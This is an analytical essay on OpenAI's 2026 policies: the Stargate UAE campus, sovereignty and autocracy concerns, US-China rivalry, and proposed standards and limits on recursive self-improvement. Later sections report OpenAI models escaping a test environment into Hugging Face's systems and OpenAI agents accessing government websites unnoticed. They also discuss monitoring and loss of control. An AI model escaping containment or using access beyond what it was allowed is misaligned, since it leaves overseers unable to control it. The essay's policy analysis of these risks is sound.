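Neither side of that argument paid much attention to the risk of missile attacks. A war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map. The Straits Times reports that the site is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops.

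Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the plan. It would probably spread the remaining 4 GW over several sites instead of a single campus, with air defences and some facilities underground or inside mountains. The first gigawatt, costing $30 billion, would go ahead near the base with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

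On 23 November Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, though 200 MW was due by the end of the year. Epoch expects the full gigawatt in early 2028, which would give the site computing capacity equivalent to about two million Nvidia H100 chips, twice that of Abilene. Epoch's July schedule has Shackelford overtaking it in May 2028. America would still have far more computing power overall, but for a few months OpenAI's largest site could be one within range of Iranian missiles. That would be an odd result for a programme that aims to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America.

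#### How free is the country?

The UAE has no political parties, and hereditary rulers choose its president. Its Federal National Council is advisory, and only half the members are elected, by voters whom the rulers select. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the UAE 18 points out of 100 in 2025 and China 9. It classed the UAE as "Not Free". The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which uses a different method, puts both countries in its lowest category, closed autocracies.

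By either measure, the UAE is much nearer to China than to Norway, though the two countries don't score the same. The UAE is more open to foreign business than China and doesn't have a ruling party with global ambitions. But it has used technology against critics. In 2016, researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with spyware sold to governments. In 2018, an Emirati court sentenced him to ten years in prison over his online posts.

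So far the known uses of OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi are far more mundane. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that officials signed there on 2 November 2026, as Altman met the crown prince. Under one, the government turns its regulations into a form that AI can read, and OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications. The pilot covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decisions. Under another, Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, uses AI to look for investments. A five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary will bring the models to government, businesses and schools.

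Checking food permits is a good use of AI, and traceable decisions may even make officials less arbitrary. The concern is how another ministry could use the same tools. OpenAI also has more to lose from an argument with Abu Dhabi than it did in 2025. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

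### Would the Emirates have built on Chinese technology?

OpenAI chose the UAE, an autocracy, as the first partner in its programme to spread democratic AI. This choice is open to objection because OpenAI defined democratic AI partly as preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and the UAE has few institutions that could stop its government from doing so.

OpenAI's reply is that the alternative was Chinese AI. It presented the programme as a choice for countries that would "prefer to build on democratic AI rails", and Lehane had warned the White House two months earlier that China would press its own AI on countries looking for infrastructure. On this view, refusing the UAE would have sent Emirati money, data and influence to Chinese companies, and Washington would have lost leverage over a rich and well-connected state.

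The history of G42 gives this reply some support. The company used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms until American officials pressed it to choose. It then sold its Chinese holdings and began to remove the equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Access to American technology did pull an autocracy away from Chinese suppliers. But this happened a year before OpenAI for Countries existed. It shows that American chips and cloud services give the United States leverage, but it doesn't show that the UAE was about to return to Chinese suppliers without a Stargate project.

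Huawei would also have struggled to supply anything comparable. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most would stay in China. The UAE's preliminary deal was for up to 500,000 better chips a year. The UAE therefore could not have chosen a Chinese project as large as Stargate in 2025. It could have chosen a smaller one, or waited in case Huawei's output grew.

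The UAE did not have to choose between American and Chinese models, however. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The promise to cut AI ties with China evidently did not cover Chinese models that anyone can download. The combination of American chips and a Chinese model is hard to fit into OpenAI's picture of two competing sets of rails.

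The claim that China was the alternative would be much stronger if Emirati or American officials could produce a rival bid with a number of Chinese chips, a price and a delivery date. Without one, the next best evidence is what similar countries do when Washington turns them down or keeps them waiting. If they sign large contracts with Huawei, OpenAI is right about the pressure. If they wait, buy fewer American chips or run open models, the Chinese threat was mostly a sales argument.

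A real Chinese bid would justify the deal but would not make the result democratic, so evidence about conduct is also needed. Some of it would be easy to collect, since anyone in Dubai can ask the local ChatGPT about Ahmed Mansoor or the ruling families' wealth and compare the answers with those in London. OpenAI could publish the uses its Emirati contracts forbid, let outside auditors check for them, and report how often it has refused a government request. The clearest sign would be a case in which OpenAI suspended a state customer for repression and accepted the loss. If American and Chinese suppliers behaved alike when an autocratic customer asked for help with surveillance, little would remain of the difference between American and Chinese AI infrastructure.

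On present evidence, OpenAI's reply is a plausible account of how American supply competes with Chinese supply in general, but it only weakly explains why this deal happened at this size. The most natural explanation is that the UAE had money, energy and land, wanted the best chips, and could get them only from American companies.

### Sovereignty or dependence?

OpenAI talks about sovereignty almost as often as democracy. It said that OpenAI for Countries would help governments "build sovereign AI capability", and that Stargate UK would suit work "where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance and national security. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Malaysia in May 2025, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." On the same panel, G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, was more guarded. He said countries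 would have to be inventive, for example by using open-source models in government services where other options cost too much, and added, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get."

A local data centre gives a government more control than using ChatGPT from a server in Texas. The country's data stays under its own law and within reach of its courts and inspectors. A cut undersea cable doesn't stop the service. The country also gains engineers, power plants and buildings that it would keep if the American partners left.

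But storing data locally gives a country less control than it seems to. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data from American companies wherever they store it, so a US court could still reach a hospital's records in Abu Dhabi or Newcastle if OpenAI holds them. In Kwon's comparison, the country does the steering, but OpenAI controls the model weights, decides who can access them and chooses which models each site receives, while the US government controls the supply of new chips.

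If OpenAI withdrew from Abu Dhabi, G42 would probably keep the buildings and the chips, but OpenAI's models would presumably stop working, since the company protects them with encryption and hardware security features. The government could switch to an open-weight model and go on checking food permits, though perhaps slightly less well. If the US government blocked further chip exports, nothing would change at first, but without replacements the data centre would fall behind within a few years. The UAE can therefore partly replace the quality and convenience it gets from OpenAI, but not the hardware it gets from the United States.

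That dependence is mutual when the country is as rich as the UAE. If the partnership ended, OpenAI would lose a gigawatt of computing power, a large customer and possibly an investor, while G42 would be left with tens of billions of dollars' worth of American equipment, so neither is likely to act lightly. A poorer country that rents a few thousand GPUs has much less leverage. If OpenAI did pause Stargate UK because of energy prices and regulation, even Britain could not count on the capacity that OpenAI had advertised as sovereign.

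The Abu Dhabi campus is on Emirati soil, but the two governments reserved its capacity for American cloud companies and approved providers, who hope to serve up to half the world's population from there. Ellison says the first gigawatt alone could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. For much of the campus, then, the UAE is closer to a landlord than to an owner of its own AI. It gets real influence and a good income, but it doesn't design the AI its tenants provide and couldn't keep producing it if they left.

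A government can gain more independence without a domestic AI company that matches OpenAI. It can keep staff who can run open-weight models, store its data in formats that any model can use, and write a right to continued service into the contract. The UAE is already doing some of this with K2 Think. But K2 Think is built on a Chinese model, so the UAE gained this independence from OpenAI with help from China, which OpenAI's programme was meant to keep out.

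## Does OpenAI want to compete with China, cooperate with it, or both?

OpenAI set up its overseas programme partly to draw governments away from Chinese technology. During 2026 its leaders also repeatedly called for international rules on advanced AI, and at least one of their proposals included China as a member. They usually wanted the United States to lead, and they said much less about who would enforce the rules.

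### From New Delhi to the Financial Times

On 12 February OpenAI sent Congress the memo accusing DeepSeek of free-riding on American work. A week later Altman spoke at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a meeting of governments and AI companies. He said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to coordinate AI, and that such a body would especially need to respond quickly as circumstances changed. He had already made the IAEA comparison in 2023. In New Delhi he also warned that centralising AI "in one company or country" could lead to ruin.

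The IAEA's members include the United States, China and most other countries, so a body on that model would presumably include China from the start. The IAEA's board can report violations to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't impose sanctions itself, and the United States and China can each veto sanctions in the Council. Altman's warning about ruin is also hard to reconcile with seeking a lasting US lead, unless American companies share the technology as he proposed in 2024.

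In May, before Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane proposed a global AI safety body that the United States would lead and China would join. In 2024 Altman had asked only for dialogue with China. Membership goes further than dialogue, because members normally have some say in the rules and some right to know whether others are following them. Fourteen months before his proposal, Lehane had asked American diplomats to coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. A government can pursue both policies at once, as Washington did when it negotiated arms control with Moscow while restricting technology exports to it. But China would be joining a body led by a country that was trying to shut Chinese companies out of other markets.

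The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called on 17 June for a US-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Altman took up the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. Wright's *America First* (2026) quotes Altman's central proposal, a "US-led international forum" that would establish accepted standards, provide impartial expert analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

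The last job would give the forum some power. A country that broke the rules could lose access to American AI, but this would matter to it only if it couldn't get something nearly as good elsewhere, so the incentive depends on the US lead. Taken literally, the offer would also cover China if it joined and complied, even though OpenAI blocks users in China and had asked Washington to keep the best chips from the country.

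Impartial analysis would be harder to provide than access. Wright reports that Altman also proposed a 5% stake for the Trump administration. A government that owned part of an AI developer would have a conflict of interest if it hosted a forum that judged the developer's models.

On 27 July, less than four weeks after the op-ed, The Next Web reported that Altman was again describing the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarians. It contrasted his pitch with Anthropic's preference for tighter controls on chip exports.

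### Standards without licences

The September proposals were more technical, and much of their content was about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems speed up or carry out the development of more capable successors. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), discussed how to pace RSI and called for international coordination. OpenAI then published papers on standards on 9 and 21 September.

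The later paper, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, has a section headed "The United States should lead". The standards work would build on countries' AI safety institutes, as Altman had suggested in 2024. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would run the work with national industry bodies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI named: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

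OpenAI suggested three subjects for the standards:

- How to measure progress towards RSI, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company.
- How people should oversee automated research, and which processes should trigger an immediate human review.
- How to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

OpenAI warned that careless recursive self-improvement (RSI) could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understood. It wrote that fully autonomous RSI was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. But its first goal in the same paper was to build an automated AI researcher, while finding ways for people to stay involved. The standards would therefore apply to work OpenAI was already doing and wanted to continue.

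The international rules OpenAI proposed would have little force of their own. Constantin quotes OpenAI as writing that they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. In 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for licensing, which he wanted on a global scale. By September 2026 OpenAI publicly expressed much more worry about losing control of AI than it had in the 2024 op-ed, but it was asking for weaker international rules than Altman had in 2023.

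OpenAI compared its plan with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority. Aviation standards are effective because national laws enforce them. A country certifies an aircraft before it may carry passengers, and it can refuse flights by airlines from a country with poor safety oversight. OpenAI's standards could gain similar force if governments made them a condition for selling AI in their markets, but that would closely resemble the licences OpenAI said it wasn't proposing. The comparison also fits poorly with US leadership, because China belongs to the main international bodies in both fields and the United States does not permanently head any of them.

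China is missing from the list of ten, although it has had a rough equivalent of a safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, since early 2025. OpenAI said the standards should not favour particular countries. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define the standards. Beijing has an obvious reason not to, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls against China.

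Incident reporting is probably the most realistic part of the paper. If an AI agent escaped a test environment and reached the internet, and engineers shut it down within an hour, an American official might treat that as a grave warning and a Chinese official as a routine fault, or the other way round. A promise to report serious incidents is of little use until both sides agree on which incidents are serious. A common scale for rating them would also do little to reduce the United States' lead, because an incident report need not reveal a model's weights or how a company trained it.

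At the same time, OpenAI was discussing a private standards body, and on 15 September it said it was working on one with other large AI companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body was modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. That is presumably the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine or expel its members. It has that power because federal law requires most brokerages to join. A purely voluntary AI body could set rules, but a developer that disliked them could leave, and Chinese developers might never join.

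On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. China is one of the Council's five permanent members, so he was addressing the Chinese government as well as US allies. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but OpenAI's paper two days earlier had left each government to decide whether to adopt such standards.

### The essay of 30 November

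Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Altman and Brockman looked at AI through three "overlapping lenses": commercial, national and human. Through the commercial lens, competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The national lens concerns security, because countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Altman and Brockman wrote of countries in general, so the reasoning applies to China as much as to the United States. The essay's opening concern, that people should keep their freedom and humanity should keep control over the future, fits best under the human lens.

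The commercial and national lenses favour building AI faster than a rival, but the human lens gives every country a reason to hold back, because losing control of AI would hurt the winner of a race too. The 2024 op-ed, by contrast, treated a US lead and a good outcome for humanity as nearly the same thing.

#### Two principles

The essay's first principle is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and that these limits can rise. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a post on X in which Altman said the limits could increase as confidence in safety measures grew and "as human capabilities grow". So if better tools let people understand and check more of what an AI system did, developers could build a more capable one.

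The second principle is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, since a developer that can't tell what its model is doing also can't tell whether its other safeguards are working.

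Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. But Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They left it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In its 2023 post on superintelligence, OpenAI similarly wanted people around the world to set the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

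The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its practical effect so far, because no developer could break a limit that has no number. But it's too harsh on the idea, since a limit that rises only after a developer proves its safeguards work would still stop anyone who couldn't prove it. It matters who judges the proof, because a developer judging its own would have a strong reason to pass itself.

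On the same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that did include numbers. Landymore reports that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei had previously called for 60 days. These commitments are small and cover only one company, but outsiders could in principle check whether Anthropic kept them.

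#### Measuring a limit

OpenAI proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and called it its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To find its perplexity, a tester shows it a text it has not seen before and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

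perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity would be 5, so a lower score is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, which developers try to reduce in the first and usually largest stage of training.

Pachocki had argued for using perplexity as a measure the previous week and published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post, which said that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Publishing the scores is better evidence than any of OpenAI's speeches that the company is willing to give something up for cooperation. Mowshowitz also quotes Tenobrus, of the AI evaluation group METR, who doubted that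 perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, since developers keep getting more from the same chips.

Perplexity would be a poor basis for a limit on its own. Two developers can compare scores only if they use the same text and correct for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. The score also describes the base model, before the reinforcement learning that has made recent models much better at reasoning. A developer could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still make its model far more capable. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that fairly small language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, long before anyone called a model superintelligent.

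Checking compliance across borders would be easier for some Chinese models than for American ones. Anyone can download an open-weight base model and measure its perplexity. For a closed model like OpenAI's, other governments would have to trust the company or get access for an inspector.

#### What a threshold does to a lead

OpenAI argues that rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and it wrote that its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost". The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose the best American developer is eight months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and needs six months to prove its safeguards at some threshold. If the rival ignores the threshold, the gap shrinks to two months. If the rival also has to spend six months proving its safeguards, the gap returns to eight months once both have finished.

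So an agreement with China could protect the US lead, and an American developer could want one for purely competitive reasons. But China can see this too, and it would gain ground if only American laboratories stopped. Washington would therefore need to offer China something or convince it that losing control of AI was a danger to China too. An agreement could also fail to protect the US lead if a threshold were very hard to pass. If the American developer needed two years to prove its safeguards, its rival would reach the same threshold in that time and catch up.

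A limit hurts the leader most, and OpenAI may not be the leader. In July, Edwards (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman seeks new world order for AI* that the company was slowly losing ground to Google and Anthropic.

Even some people who want human control doubt that anyone knows how to set such a limit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak to use AI monitoring and well-behaved AI systems to keep dangerous ones in check. Mowshowitz argues that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows no good way to set or implement one. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies reject handing control to AI but have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman at least accept that option in principle.

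### What Washington and Beijing did

The Trump administration had little interest in a world body at the start of the year. The day after Altman's speech in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States and China then joined the summit's voluntary closing declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI.

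By September the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI directly. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other when an AI incident became a national security risk. They met on the weekend before OpenAI's paper of 21 September, so the paper didn't prompt the meeting. But Curi expected industry recommendations to heavily influence the American approach, and a notification agreement would need a common scale of severity.

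Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, called the American outreach tentative and mentioned a possible hotline to prevent misunderstandings. The White House was due to host Xi that week. Reuters' *OpenAI Calls for US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) added that several industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, which made AI a main topic at the UN General Assembly. A hotline is a much more modest step than a standards-setting forum, because it helps two rivals avoid a crisis without requiring either to slow down or accept inspections.

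At home, the Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, AI executives and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. He points out that OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company had not noticed this at the time, so its board could not have audited it then.

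Altman told Vanity Fair in October that Trump's AI accord, presumably this document, was "much better than nothing" (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). He thought more would be needed and that policymakers had not yet felt how fast AI was improving. OpenAI therefore accepted an agreement without an enforcer.

China's most direct response was to take part in the talks between Bessent and He. More broadly, it disagrees with OpenAI about who should lead. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. Beijing was therefore willing to join an international AI body, but it wanted to help found that body and had little reason to prefer joining an American one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a Brookings briefing for a dialogue held in July, already described the two countries as moving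 apart.

The American government also kept competing. In mid-November, two weeks before Altman and Brockman's essay, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. By early December, neither government had adopted the forum or the thresholds OpenAI had proposed.

### A reversal, a bargaining position or two audiences?

The 2026 record could be read as OpenAI changing its mind. Lehane's proposal to make China a member of a shared body doesn't fit well with Altman's "no third option", and neither does a promise to forgo superintelligence rather than lose control of it. The danger OpenAI emphasises has changed too. The op-ed was about governments misusing AI that obeyed them, whereas the papers of late 2026 are largely about AI that people can no longer oversee.

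But the op-ed had already called for worldwide norms and talks with China. OpenAI also never withdrew the contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI. Altman used it again less than four weeks after his Financial Times article, and Dan Driscoll's job at OpenAI, announced in November, is partly to promote it. OpenAI changed its view of the main danger much more than its view of which country should lead.

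Alternatively, OpenAI may want the United States to get ahead and then use its lead to negotiate. The July forum fits this explanation well, because members would get American technology in return for following the rules. Altman's renewed pitch that month also fits, since a negotiator has no reason to give up an advantage before the other side agrees to anything.

This strategy would probably work better on India or Brazil than on China. India and Brazil want American AI and could lose access to it, though the availability of Chinese open-weight models weakens that threat. China already has little access to American chips and models to lose. Washington could offer to relax some export controls in return for checks on Chinese laboratories, but OpenAI has pressed for strict controls, and its reported proposals don't include such a trade. The United States could more easily offer to restrain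 its own AI development, but that would mean giving up some of the speed that produced its lead.

OpenAI's messages may also differ because they were meant for different audiences. The best evidence is the week in February when it warned Congress about DeepSeek and then spoke in New Delhi about international coordination. The company also stressed US leadership to Congress in 2018 and 2023, but not in documents for a global readership. The Next Web covered Altman's July pitch alongside a dispute over American export controls, which suggests that he was at least partly addressing US policymakers.

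However, differences in audience can't explain everything. Lehane wrote OpenAI's toughest submission on China and also proposed Chinese membership. The September paper called for Washington itself to lead the cooperation, and the Financial Times article, written for an international readership, still put the United States in charge. The November essay contains arguments for both competition and limits.

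OpenAI therefore seems to want both competition and cooperation. It wants American companies to win the competition for chips, customers and influence over the rules, and it wants China to accept common limits on AI that could escape human control. The bargaining explanation explains the most about this position, while the choice of audience explains why OpenAI sometimes emphasizes one goal much more than the other.

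These aims would conflict if an American developer reached a threshold it could not safely pass and no agreement restrained China. A company that put staying ahead first would then have a reason to continue. As worded, the promise Altman and Brockman made in November contains no exception for a lab with a Chinese rival close behind.

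## What role does a US lead play in OpenAI's stated theory of safety?

OpenAI has explained at length how it hopes to make AI safe, mostly without mentioning the United States or China. It gives its reasons for wanting a US lead mainly in its policy papers, so readers have to infer how a lead would improve safety.

### Learning from each release

OpenAI gives its fullest account of the theory in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, and that there was little it could do beforehand except treat its existing systems with exaggerated caution. It therefore at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator it announced in 2019. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way. If progress is gradual, a developer can learn how to make the next system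 safe by watching how people use the current one, and society has time to adjust. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

OpenAI worries about three kinds of failure. Misuse is when people use AI in ways that break laws or violate democratic values, for example through censorship, surveillance or fraud. Misalignment could range from unintended side effects of a task to AI undermining human control. Societal disruption is the harm, such as growing inequality, that rapid change can cause even when the technology works as intended.

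OpenAI relies mainly on layered safeguards. It trains models to hold to certain values and resist manipulation, monitors them after release, and protects its systems from intruders, so that a disaster happens only if every layer fails. If three independent safeguards each missed one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. The protection is much weaker if the layers share a flaw, such as relying on a model not to hide its intentions. OpenAI also looks for safety methods that improve as models become more capable, such as using AI to find faults in AI's work. It believes this could eventually help align superintelligence, but conceded that this was "not yet proven". It also wants people to remain able to switch systems off, even ones that can copy themselves.

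In *Our principles*, dated 26 April, Altman (2026) put more weight on the rest of society, writing that no AI laboratory can ensure a good future alone. For example, he wrote that if models make it easier to create a new pathogen, society will need defences that work against any pathogen. He called this resilience and described it as an extension of iterative deployment, because society has to absorb each new level of AI capability, "and that requires time". In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compared resilience with the seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests that made cars broadly beneficial.

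Both texts also treat spreading power as a safety measure. Altman contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people. Altman and Pachocki thought a future "where power is broadly distributed" would be safer, because concentrated power makes societies fragile.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their contained environment during internal tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This exposed a gap in the idea of learning from release, because the model that escaped was unreleased and there had been no public use to learn from. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical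 capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

### Countries in the safety texts

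OpenAI's stated theory of safety hardly mentions countries. The 2025 page has one sentence about rival states, in which OpenAI warned that access to AGI will determine economic success and that authoritarian regimes could pull ahead of democratic ones if they make better use of it. OpenAI put this sentence under societal disruption, not under misuse, where it put surveillance and censorship. "Our principles" mentions neither China nor a US lead. The only explicit reference to America in "Built for broad benefit" is to a rural town that gets electricity in the 1920s. Altman and Pachocki mentioned national competition there only as part of the problem, as a source of incentives that are "hard to escape".

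This could reflect a division of labour, with some staff writing about models and others about countries. But OpenAI (2026) said in its June 2026 public policy agenda that Altman's principles also shape its policy engagement, so its case for a US lead should fit its theory of safety.

### Four things a lead could do

OpenAI's texts support four accounts of what a US lead is for, some much more clearly than others.

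| What the lead would do | How clearly OpenAI makes the claim | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep authoritarian states from using AI to dominate | Stated outright | Misuse and concentrated power |
| Give developers time to slow down for safety | Implied for cyberdefence; for alignment, only attributed by others | Misalignment, and misuse by hackers |
| Give the United States leverage to set world standards | Stated outright | Misuse or misalignment, depending on the standards |
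| Bring in revenue and computing power for safety work | Implied, and for OpenAI more than for the country | Whichever risk the company spends them on |

Only extra time and common standards could reduce misalignment directly, because they could lead developers to build their systems more carefully. Developers can spend money on more capable models as easily as on alignment research.

#### Keeping authoritarian states from dominating

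OpenAI has repeatedly linked an American lead to AI that is democratic and widely beneficial. According to Tech.co's *ChatGPT Owner on AI*, OpenAI's January 2025 Economic Blueprint called AI a race that America "can and must win" and argued that the country had to lead to stop autocrats from shaping AI for their own ends. That October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that the American lead "ensures that AI will be built to benefit as many people as possible". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's policy newsletter issue *Keeping America out in front on AI* listed American leadership as the foundation for democratic AI around the world.

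The case for a US lead is strongest when the alternative is an authoritarian lead. An authoritarian government with the best AI would have no independent courts, free press or legal opposition to restrain it, while an American company or president would have all three. On that view, even an imperfect American leader is safer. But "ensures" is too strong, because Americans could use a lead either to share AI widely or to keep most of the benefits.

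This purpose has almost nothing to do with misalignment. An American model that escaped human control would be as dangerous as a Chinese one.

#### Time to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, but would have no time to spare if its rival were level with it.

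OpenAI's safety texts do not make this argument. The company usually wants developers to slow down together. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as it approached recursive self-improvement. In April 2026 Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. In June he and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development. By September OpenAI was telling governments that meeting safety bars should take priority over growth in capability if the two conflicted.

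Pachocki came closer to the argument that month. He said OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. A developer with a lead could pause more easily, but Pachocki didn't cite a lead as the reason OpenAI could do so.

OpenAI implies that a lead gives time for cyberdefence. In October 2026 it described a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers have similar tools. This window depends on trustworthy people getting the best models first. It gives other organisations time to fix their software, but gives OpenAI no extra time to check its models. Pachocki even called the need for defence the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warned against letting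 it excuse recklessness.

The Trump administration draws the opposite conclusion from the race. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. By Bessent's reasoning, the United States should never give up any of its lead for safety, because any pause brings China closer, so the lead would provide no extra time for safety work.

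#### Leverage over standards

In its August 2025 post about California, OpenAI wrote that national standards were becoming global ones "by virtue of US leadership". According to the 2026 newsletter, the United States had an opportunity to lead in creating global standards but first needed a strong national framework, with CAISI playing a central part in deciding which models to review and how quickly.

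A US lead could help spread safety rules in at least two ways. Washington could make access to the best American models conditional on following the rules, which was the idea behind the forum Altman proposed in July. Other governments might also adopt American tests because their companies already use American models and developing different tests would be expensive. The second way depends more on a lead in adoption than in capability.

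Altman also expected the forum to be a check on American companies. SiliconANGLE quotes him as calling it a possible "governance mechanism over the labs" that would stop competition for customers from pushing them into a reckless race. This is the clearest connection OpenAI has made between American leadership and misalignment, since a developer that rushes is more likely to miss signs that its model is misbehaving.

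In the newsletter, the US lead helps to set safety rules, but the rules are also meant to preserve the lead. OpenAI wrote that America had a lead and needed "a policy framework that helps us extend it". It wanted safety reviews to be predictable and quick, partly so that the people defending American and allied networks would get new tools in time. Safety and extending the lead are compatible while reviews are fast. If a review found a problem that took a year to fix, the framework could not serve both goals, and the newsletter does not indicate which would take priority.

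Countries can also develop common standards without one of them being far ahead. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that frontier risks cross borders and that nations should work together on compatible safety frameworks.

#### Money and computing power

OpenAI implies that safety work depends on commercial and technical success. Pachocki wrote that around 2017 the company sought far more computing power than it had planned, because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He also argued that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. For example, training models on human feedback was key to the first AI assistants, and researchers can monitor a model's written reasoning only because developers built models that reason in writing. A laboratory far behind the frontier would find it harder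 to make the next such discovery.

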